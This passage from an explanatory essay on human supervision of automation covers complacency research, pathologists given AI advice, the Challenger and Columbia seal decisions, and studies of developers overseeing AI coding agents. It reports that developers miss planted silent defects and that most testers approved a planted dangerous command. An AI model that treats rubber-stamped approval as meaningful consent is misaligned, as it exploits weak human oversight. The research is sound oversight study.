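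In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered this criticism, which David Woods had also helped to develop. They argued that researchers can measure states such as trust and situation awareness separately from the performance those states are supposed to explain. Parasuraman and Manzey take the same position on complacency. The study of air traffic controllers, for example, recorded eye movements as well as missed conflicts, and a controller could in principle have looked often and still missed the conflict.

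Parasuraman and colleagues decided which participants would get a monitor with constant reliability, then counted the failures each group caught. The finding that constant reliability leads to more missed failures is therefore not circular. The further claim that it does so by making people complacent is an inference, because the main evidence for complacency was the missed failures themselves. Eye tracking only partly fills this gap, because people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

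The criticism is stronger for accidents, because an investigator has one operator, one outcome and usually no record of where that operator was looking. The NTSB blamed the Royal Majesty's grounding partly on "overreliance", and it could point to specific checks that the officers had skipped, such as comparing the GPS with the Loran-C. Those skipped checks explain more than the word "overreliance", which would have added nothing if the Board's only evidence had been that the officers missed the error.

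Dekker also associates such terms with blaming individuals and ignoring faults in the system. Mica Endsley, who developed much of the theory of situation awareness, denies that using the concept implies any blame, according to Carsten and Vanderhaegen. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue, however, that the term "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the user, which leads organisations to favour training and new procedures even where these do not address the cause. Skitka's results give this argument some support, since telling her participants to verify everything did not make them verify more effectively.

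### When a check is worth making

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a different objection in 2000. An operator with several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent because of a missed signal is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They argued that researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would check, and call an operator complacent only if they check less often than that.

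The simplest version of such a standard compares the cost of a check with the loss that it can be expected to prevent. A check is worth making when

probability of failure × loss from an undetected failure > cost of the check

In an invented example, a technician supervises a machine that labels batches of paint tins. If the machine puts the wrong labels on a batch and nobody notices, correcting the mistake later takes 500 minutes. Inspecting a batch takes 1 minute and always reveals the error. Suppose that the machine mislabels 1 batch in 1,000. The expected loss from leaving a batch unchecked is

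1/1,000 × 500 = 0.5 minutes

which is less than the minute that the check would take. The technician should therefore leave the batches alone. Over 1,000 batches, inspecting every one would take 1,000 minutes and prevent a single loss of 500. Now suppose that the firm changes its label supplier, the new labels stick to each other, and the machine mislabels 1 batch in 100. The expected loss becomes

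1/100 × 500 = 5 minutes

and every batch is worth inspecting. A technician who goes on skipping the checks will cost the firm an average of 4 minutes a batch, or 4,000 minutes over 1,000 batches.

The technician's reasoning is still sound, but the failure rate it relies on is wrong. The technician learned that rate from the old labels and has not tested it with the new ones. The habit of not checking helps keep this inherited assumption unexamined, because someone who never inspects a batch cannot see errors becoming more common. The technician will find out only when customers complain, which might take weeks.

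Occasional spot checks would not help much. If the technician inspects 1 batch in 20 and the machine mislabels 1 in 100, the inspections will find an average of one error in every 2,000 batches. Checking heavily just after a known change works better. Inspecting the first 300 batches with the new labels would take 300 minutes, less than the time lost to one undetected error. If failures occur independently at the 1-in-100 rate, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the old failure rate, that chance would be 26%, so a single error would be a reason to keep inspecting but not proof that the rate had changed.

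The same comparison shows when skipping a check is hard to defend. The Royal Majesty's grounding cost about $7 million. If checking the GPS against the Loran-C took $10 worth of an officer's time, it would be worth doing whenever the chance that it would prevent such a grounding was more than about 1 in 700,000. The officers could have thought the risk was low and still had good reason to check.

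In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson applied Moray's standard to the three-task type of experiment. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared it with data from earlier participants. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the other participants, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

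In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, while in the paint example the failure rate determines the best strategy. The ideal rate of checking evidently depends on the task and on which costs the researcher counts. This makes Moray's standard difficult to apply outside a laboratory, where people may not know the failure rate or agree on the loss.

Skitka offers some evidence that people who check less are not always using their time well. If her aided participants had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked better than the unaided group. Their tracking was not significantly better, and they found the experiment just as difficult. They also followed wrong directions when the correct answer was on the same screen and checking it would have taken very little effort.

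### Pathologists with an AI adviser

Software now gives advice that is much harder to check than a gauge, such as an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Pathologists normally estimate this by eye, because counting takes too long, and their estimates differ widely. A genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work, so if a pathologist puts the percentage too high, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

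Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 images. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They first worked alone, then repeated the task on the same images at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only 10 seconds. The researchers used a real program with its real mistakes. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing.

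The AI's advice reduced the mean error of participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But participants who changed their answers to agree with the AI were more often wrong than right to do so. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, a participant switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing correct advice.

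The 7% is a share of all the aided judgements, including the many in which the AI was correct, so it would be higher as a share of only those in which the AI was wrong. But everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and no comparison group judged the images twice without it. Such estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 answers might have changed without the AI.

A statistical model of the final estimates gives a more detailed picture. It assigned a weight of 0.55 to the participant's own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. If a pathologist would have said 20% alone and the AI said 40%, those weights give

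0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6%

leaving aside the model's constant term. The pathologist has moved less than halfway towards the AI, which seems cautious, but the answer is now on the other side of the 25% threshold. Averaging two independent and reasonably good estimates is usually sensible, and it probably explains much of the improvement in accuracy. The participants also gave the AI less weight when its advice was poor, but they could not disregard it altogether.

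There were 19 of these reversals with the time limit and 19 without. Under time pressure they were more serious, with a mean error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, and the AI's weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an expert's confidence in an aided judgement is a poor sign that the expert has checked it.

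Earlier studies of doctors had similar results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis which found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved their estimates about 54% of the way towards its answer. Most of this research concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and uses small samples, so the exact rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

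The pathology program also depended on an assumption about its input data. Its developers had trained it on one public collection of breast cancer images, but the experiment used images from three collections, including one of bowel cancer. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to differences between the collections. The screen marked the cells that the program had detected, so participants could look for errors by comparing the marks with the tissue, but they had only 10 seconds for each image.

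## Challenger: how a known fault became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging a seal in the booster rockets, and they had repeatedly agreed that it was safe to fly. The case concerns expert review rather than automation, but it matters for the supervision of machines because it is the source of the concept of normalization of deviance, which writers have since applied to hospitals, refineries and, more recently, AI agents.

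### The joint and its assumptions

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, known as a field joint, a lip on one segment fitted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, running all the way round the booster, sealed the gap. Putty filled the space between the O-rings and the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure on the putty would compress the air behind it and push the primary O-ring into the gap. The secondary O-ring was there to seal the joint if the primary failed.

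The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the disaster to this design. Thiokol had assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings, that pressure inside the booster would tighten the joint, and that the secondary O-ring would work if the primary failed.

Thiokol had based the joint on that of the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, and added a second O-ring, which made the new joint look safer. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together and kept most of the pressure off its single ring. Thiokol's joint had only putty, and the longer lip needed to fit the second ring made it bend more easily. Like AECL with the Therac-25, Thiokol reused a design without the protection that had helped to keep it safe. A 1982 document justifying the joint still cited the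 Titan's success. In 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, told NASA that the Titan had flown over a thousand joints without a failure, but he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

In 1977, four years before the first flight, Thiokol had evidence against its assumption that pressure would close the booster joints. Its engineers used water to pressurize a booster case to about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor. The case was strong enough, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm). Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems and planned no further tests. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found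 no reply to either.

### From violation to acceptable risk

The damage began on the shuttle's second flight. The table includes nozzle joints, which connected the booster's case to its exhaust nozzle and also had two O-rings.

| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary O-ring in a field joint by 0.053 inches | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
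| During 1982 | The secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Stopped classifying the joint as redundant, then waived the rule that required redundancy |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded one field-joint ring and one nozzle ring | Accepted that erosion might happen again |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
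| June 1985 | On an April flight, a primary nozzle ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded the secondary | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

In 1984 the argument for accepting erosion was that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, by Thiokol's calculation, and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. That left a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with a later test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing.

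The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this reasoning. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the engineers can't claim a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Similarly, the designers had not intended the O-rings to erode, so the erosion was a sign of something they did not understand.

A safety check probably made the damage worse. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the two O-rings to look for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could later pass through them in a narrow jet. According to the Commission, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure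 increased. Engineers at both organisations knew of this effect and accepted it to be sure the rings could seal.

### How each review relied on the one before

Before every launch, the contractor, Thiokol, presented any problems to Marshall, which passed a summary up to NASA headquarters. The reviews after the January 1985 flight show how a conclusion could outlast the reasons for it. Thiokol gave Marshall a detailed analysis warning that cold had made gas more likely to get past the O-rings. An 18-page version went to the next level of review. Headquarters received a single chart that did not mention temperature. It listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited a review held almost a year earlier.

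Neither reason was sound by then. The earlier review had considered a jet of gas striking a ring that had already sealed. In January 1985, gas had flowed past rings that had not yet sealed, and according to the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, this eroded them much faster. NASA had also officially stopped treating the joint as redundant in December 1982, although many managers still believed the secondary ring would work except in rare cases where the parts fitted badly.

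NASA also tended to stop tracking an anomaly if it fell within the "data base" of earlier flights. Under such a rule, the worst damage that one review accepts becomes part of the standard for the next. A bad flight can therefore loosen the standard, and later flights with less damage do not tighten it.

The nozzle ring failure in April 1985 was unprecedented. The ring had lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the latest model's maximum of 0.070. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints too. He replied that the model applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a leak check at the old, lower pressure had probably missed a defective ring. His explanation was specific and may have been correct, but the presentation to headquarters omitted the fact that the damage had exceeded the prediction.

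In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, so it did not come up as an open constraint in the final review. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

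### Damage and launch temperature

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The joint temperature at launch was 31 °F (−1 °C).

The Commission's records give a joint temperature for each of the 24 earlier flights:

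| Condition of the O-rings | Joint temperature at launch (°F) |
|---|---|
| Damage in a field joint | 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70, 75 |
| Damage in a nozzle joint only | 67, 67, 70, 75, 76, 76, 81 |
| No damage in either | 66, 67, 67, 68, 70, 72, 73, 79, 80 |
| Boosters lost at sea | 80 |

The managers looked only at the seven flights with field joint damage. Those flights show no obvious temperature pattern, since three of them launched at 70 °F or above. But all 16 flights with intact field joints launched at 66 °F or above. Field joints were damaged on all four flights below that temperature and on only three of the 20 others.

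If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights with recovered boosters would all be among the seven with field-joint damage is

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. The higher leak-check pressure might seem to explain this, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it for field joints. But among the 15 flights after the change, the same calculation still gives about 1 in 90. The pattern is much weaker if nozzle damage counts as well, at about 1 in 9, so the answer depends partly on which joints an engineer thought relevant.

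The Commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65 °F, but four flights are weak evidence for that conclusion. Flight data also could not settle what would happen at 31 °F, because that was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch. Thiokol had other evidence from bench tests in 1985, in which its engineers squeezed an O-ring and then moved the metal surfaces apart, as ignition would. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

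### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan was already preparing a paper on secrecy in organisations when Challenger was lost, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. She was looking for an example of an organisation that broke rules, and the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", as she put it in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, so she expected to find misconduct.

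She changed her mind in the National Archives. Vaughan used the original documents and interviews to reconstruct each decision about the joint in order, considering what people knew at the time and what their technical terms meant to them. She came to think that the Commission had misunderstood NASA's language, and therefore its decisions. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first came out in 1996. It describes a cycle that the people responsible for the joint went through again and again:

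1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They formally acknowledged that it might be dangerous.
3. They investigated the cause, ran tests and sometimes made a repair.
4. They concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable and recorded their reasons.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, and similar damage seemed less alarming the next time.

Through these decisions, the work group developed a shared way of thinking that Vaughan calls its culture. The group's members did not think they were lowering a standard, because each decision followed a technical analysis and differed only slightly from the previous one. Vaughan thinks this culture could not have lasted without two other conditions.

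One was production pressure. NASA had chosen Thiokol largely because its bid was cheap, and the shuttle had a demanding launch schedule. In Vaughan's account, this pressure shaped what people regarded as good engineering, as well as tempting them to break rules. Compromises between cost, schedule and safety were therefore "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike" (quoted by SuperSummary).

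The other was structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from learning things even when nobody is hiding them. AHRQ (2005), the US government's healthcare quality agency, summarises this as knowledge dispersed among silos. One example is the shrinking presentation to headquarters. Another is the 1985 launch constraint, which NASA's senior managers apparently did not know about. John Young, head of NASA's astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

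### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The Commission took a harsher view of the managers than Vaughan did. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared their decisions to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

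The main disagreement is over whether managers knew how dangerous the joint was. Comparing the flights to Russian roulette implies that they did, because a player knows the gun is loaded. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who approved the redundancy waiver, told the Commission that he and his colleagues had thought the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". People have a reason to say this after an accident, so documents from before it are better evidence. Several support Vaughan's view that managers did not know. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage and advised that it was safe to continue flying. Even Boisjoly, who warned Thiokol in July 1985 that the joint might cause a "catastrophe of the highest order", wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" until then had been to fly without fear of failure.

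Other evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. Ray had objected since 1977. Bob Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the company should stop shipping motors, though he admitted that he had not told the right people. So some experts inside the group saw the danger. Vaughan also found that NASA consistently followed its decision-making procedures. But officials handled the redundancy waiver outside the formal control board, though the board's representatives signed it. Marshall also did not report the launch constraint to senior levels, although the rules required it.

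The people who gave final approval for the launch had not heard about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's original advice against launching. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have approved it if they had known all the facts. The evidence suggests that some managers made it easier for others to overlook the danger, but it does not support the idea that managers expected a disaster and launched anyway.

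### Columbia

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. NASA could replace a few managers who gambled, but if its procedures and culture led ordinary people to accept the damage, their successors would probably do something similar.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. The damaged wing failed when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA originally treated this as an in-flight anomaly but downgraded it to an "action item" only months before the accident.

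The Columbia Accident Investigation Board enlisted Vaughan's help and concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA lunch she later attended, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

The pattern returned 17 years later with Columbia, which is strong evidence against blaming only the managers of 1986. Columbia is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory, because she took part in the investigation and so it was not an independent test. The investigators also started from an accident that had already happened. NASA had presumably accepted other anomalies that never caused harm, and neither investigation compared those with the ones that led to the accidents.

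Robin Dillon and colleagues, whose work Sedlar and colleagues describe, plotted the number of anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission. Before each of the two disasters, reports declined as successful missions accumulated. Dillon's team thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems rather than solved them. But a maturing programme should also have fewer faults, so the decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, describes related research which found that NASA staff reported more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The number of reports therefore depends partly on what leaders appear to value.

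### Near misses in the laboratory

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended badly but, by luck, did not. Vaughan's theory implies that people tend to find such events reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this in two ways.

They first asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups gave similar ratings to the manager who succeeded and the one who escaped failure by luck, but clearly different ratings to the one who failed. An organisation that judges its managers this way will reward a lucky decision as if it were a good one.

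Other participants then ran a simulated vehicle, deciding each day what it should do in conditions that might damage its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but gave only one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members seemed to worry less about the same probability of failure, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of it.

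The effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used situations such as preparing a house for a hurricane and drilling for oil in deep water. People took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An eroded O-ring supports either interpretation, because the gas reached the ring and the ring held.

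Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar difference outside the laboratory when they analysed the safety records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents that seemed harmless.

These studies make the psychological part of Vaughan's theory more plausible, but they leave out much of what happened at NASA. The participants made quick decisions alone about a situation the researchers designed as a near miss. NASA's engineers worked in groups for years and were trying to determine whether the erosion was a near miss.

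### Research in other industries

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for research on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. They found 147 publications, 33 of which met their criteria. The most common themes included pressure to produce, the organisation's culture and a lack of bad consequences.

Many of the examples resemble what Vaughan described. Some anaesthesia staff disconnected a patient's monitors before the patient was fully awake, to free the operating room sooner. Train drivers on some routes passed warning signals so constantly that the signals lost much of their meaning. But growing used to risk was a theme in only three of the 14 healthcare papers, compared with eight of the nine on energy and processing plants.

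The review is better evidence of how researchers use the concept than of whether it is correct. Of the 33 publications, 21 relied on secondary data, and many of the rest were case studies. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested. They also searched for the concept by name, so they mostly found authors who already considered it useful and probably missed researchers who explained similar accidents in other ways.

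Later work has the same problem. *The Corruption of Project Governance Through Normalization of Deviance* uses first-hand accounts from 52 project professionals, but the researchers chose them because they concerned normalised deviance. A 2025 systematic review by Wilbanks and Gardenier, as reported by Patient Safety Solutions, calls normalised deviance a major contributor to medical errors in surgery. To measure that contribution, researchers would also need to know how often the same practices occur in operations that go well.

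### Hindsight

This gap underlies a common objection to the concept. Investigators look for normalised deviance after an accident, when they know which of many departures from the rules mattered. Patient Safety Solutions notes that hospitals often blame one person for something colleagues were also doing without harm. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare (2026)* argues that investigators who do not find out how common a practice is may mistake routine adaptation for individual error.

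Vaughan could reply that she tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing what people knew at each stage, and that her theory explains why a practice became common instead of blaming the last person to follow it. The warnings from Ray, Morefield and Boisjoly also answer part of the objection, because they predate the accident and show that experts could recognise the danger in advance. They do not show that experts could have distinguished it from other problems that worried somebody and proved harmless. Testing that would require going through the records of the other anomalies NASA accepted and counting how many had attracted similar warnings.

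### When accepting an anomaly is correct

A team that stops worrying about an anomaly may have learned that it is harmless. Designers can set a limit too cautiously, and written procedures can omit necessary steps. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of a unit that makes radioactive medicines, describes operators who dealt with leaks by adding their own steps, such as cutting grooves in vials. An auditor might record these steps as deviations, although they helped keep production going.

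Successful flights should therefore have counted for something, but they counted for little. Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

and if the managers were right, it was almost 1. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have raised the managers' chance of being right from 50% to only about 56%.

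The damaged O-rings were much more informative than the safe landings, because each one showed how close the joint had come to failing. Some of that evidence was reassuring, since the deepest erosion in a field joint was still the 0.053 inches from 1981. But in 1985 gas got past primary rings, heat reached a secondary ring in a field joint, and the erosion of a nozzle ring exceeded the predicted maximum. A team learning correctly from this evidence would have become more worried that year, as Boisjoly did.

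A team can tell learning from normalization before an accident if it states in advance what would change its mind. Thiokol's maximum for erosion could have served this purpose. When erosion of the nozzle ring exceeded that maximum, NASA rightly imposed a constraint, but then let its project manager waive the constraint before every flight.

### Measuring the process beforehand

Researchers have few ways of detecting normalization while it is happening. Counting accidents does not work well, because industries with few minor incidents sometimes have unexpected large fatal accidents, as Dekker and Pitzer (2015) observe in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*. Counts of reported anomalies are also ambiguous, as NASA's declining reports show.

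New staff may be a better source because they are not yet used to local practice. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study based on hospital interviews, one person describes a clinician who at first found the hospital's loose handling of blood requests odd. After a while, the clinician said, "you just accept" that this is how things work. A hospital that interviewed new staff in their first weeks might hear about such practices while they still seemed strange.

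Patients may notice things that staff have stopped noticing, and *Sailing Too Close to the Wind? (2024)* proposes using their reports as an early sign that care is drifting towards unsafe limits. The 2026 paper on healthcare incidents suggests using electronic medical records to track how often staff depart from a procedure over time. This would show whether a departure was becoming more common, but not whether it was dangerous. Sedlar and colleagues propose experiments in which workers judge fictional scenarios that vary one factor at a time, such as pressure to produce. To test whether any of these measures gives useful warning, researchers would have to record it at many sites before anything went wrong, then compare the sites that later had accidents with those that did not.

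## AI coding agents: people who approve work they have not examined

People who supervise AI coding agents sometimes accept work they have hardly looked at. A coding agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it, and then edits files and runs commands. It relies on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text and code. Two widely used examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

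### Where the person approves the work

A person can approve an agent's work before, during and after the job. Many agents first present a plan, then may ask permission for individual actions as they carry it out. In early 2026, when Anthropic introduced an alternative, Claude Code asked by default before writing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. At the end, the person decides whether to accept the code, often after running tests, which give the code known inputs and compare its output with the right answers.

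Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents. Most were highly experienced, and 12 worked at the same technology company, so their habits may not be typical. They rarely watched an agent while it worked and relied mainly on reviewing its finished code. The review was slow because there was a lot of code and they had not written it. Many took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, skimming its summaries for signs of trouble, or treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

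Passing tests shows only that the code gives the right output for the tested inputs, which somebody chose by guessing what might go wrong. A developer who writes code by hand also has some idea of how it will handle untested cases. If an agent writes the code and the developer reads only the test results, the tests are the only safeguard left, but the developer still trusts them as much as before. AECL made a similar change when it reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25 but left out the protective circuits.

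Some of the developers understood this. One argued that people could stop reading an agent's code altogether, but only if they took full responsibility for the tests. Another read every line that would become part of a larger system. A third let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a bug would do little harm.

### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people supervise a coding agent when its mistakes are not apparent. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each task, an agent wrote one function, and the participant could read the code, edit it, run it with other inputs or question the agent.

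Participants also had to run a set of checks whose contents they could not see, and could move on only once the code passed. The instructions told them that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that every requirement was met. Each round included one task of each type:

| Condition | Code the agent first produced | Supplied checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Passed |
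| Silent defect | Broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case | Passed |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Failed, with a comment that exposed the problem |

Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They answered 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

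In one task, the agent had to write a function that kept a running total of a customer's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though cancellations were part of the task. A useful check would be to test a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero but would not with the faulty code.

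Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Cases that failed at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the supplied checks alone |
| Made some further check | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a different risk from the real one |
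| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not recognise what it meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, at least one of them by reading the code.

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never checked a risk specific to the task. People made some extra check in 92% of cases, so this was not simple complacency. But general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work, often could not reveal the defect. One participant ran the tests and the supplied checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another, whose task required code that ignored capital letters, noticed that the supplied example did not test this, so they tested it themselves and saw the code fail.

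In another five failures, the participant had produced the revealing output but did not see what it meant. People in the earlier laboratory experiments similarly looked at gauges without noticing that anything was wrong.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but more of their checks were specific to the task (63%, up from 50%), and they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%). Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the results suggest that people can get better at supervising an agent by choosing better checks, even without making more of them.

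Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

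The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so these percentages would not carry over directly to ordinary programming. They also depend heavily on the choice of defects, since participants fixed 75% of those in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A developer at work usually knows the project and has more reason to care about it. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. But real programs are much longer, and a developer whose agent is usually right gets fewer reminders to be suspicious than the participants did, because their agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks.

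### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Several participants said that seeing the agent fail had made them more suspicious. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure renews people's attention only briefly, but they call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six participants.

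Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it 39% of the time. If the failure had made people alert and the effect had then worn off, the group that always met the silent defect last should have returned to roughly that rate, but it fixed only 9%. Something else probably contributed, such as chance, the habits of the six people in that group, or tiredness by the end of each round. The improvement from 39% to 50% directly after a failure is small enough that it might be chance too.

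### What people approve in practice

Most data on real approvals come from Anthropic, and most concern permission for single actions rather than finished code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all requests if nearly all the commands were safe, so this rate does not show that users fail to read the requests.

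For a controlled study, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", which it began doing in August 2026. In this mode, an automated check blocks actions that look destructive or unauthorised.

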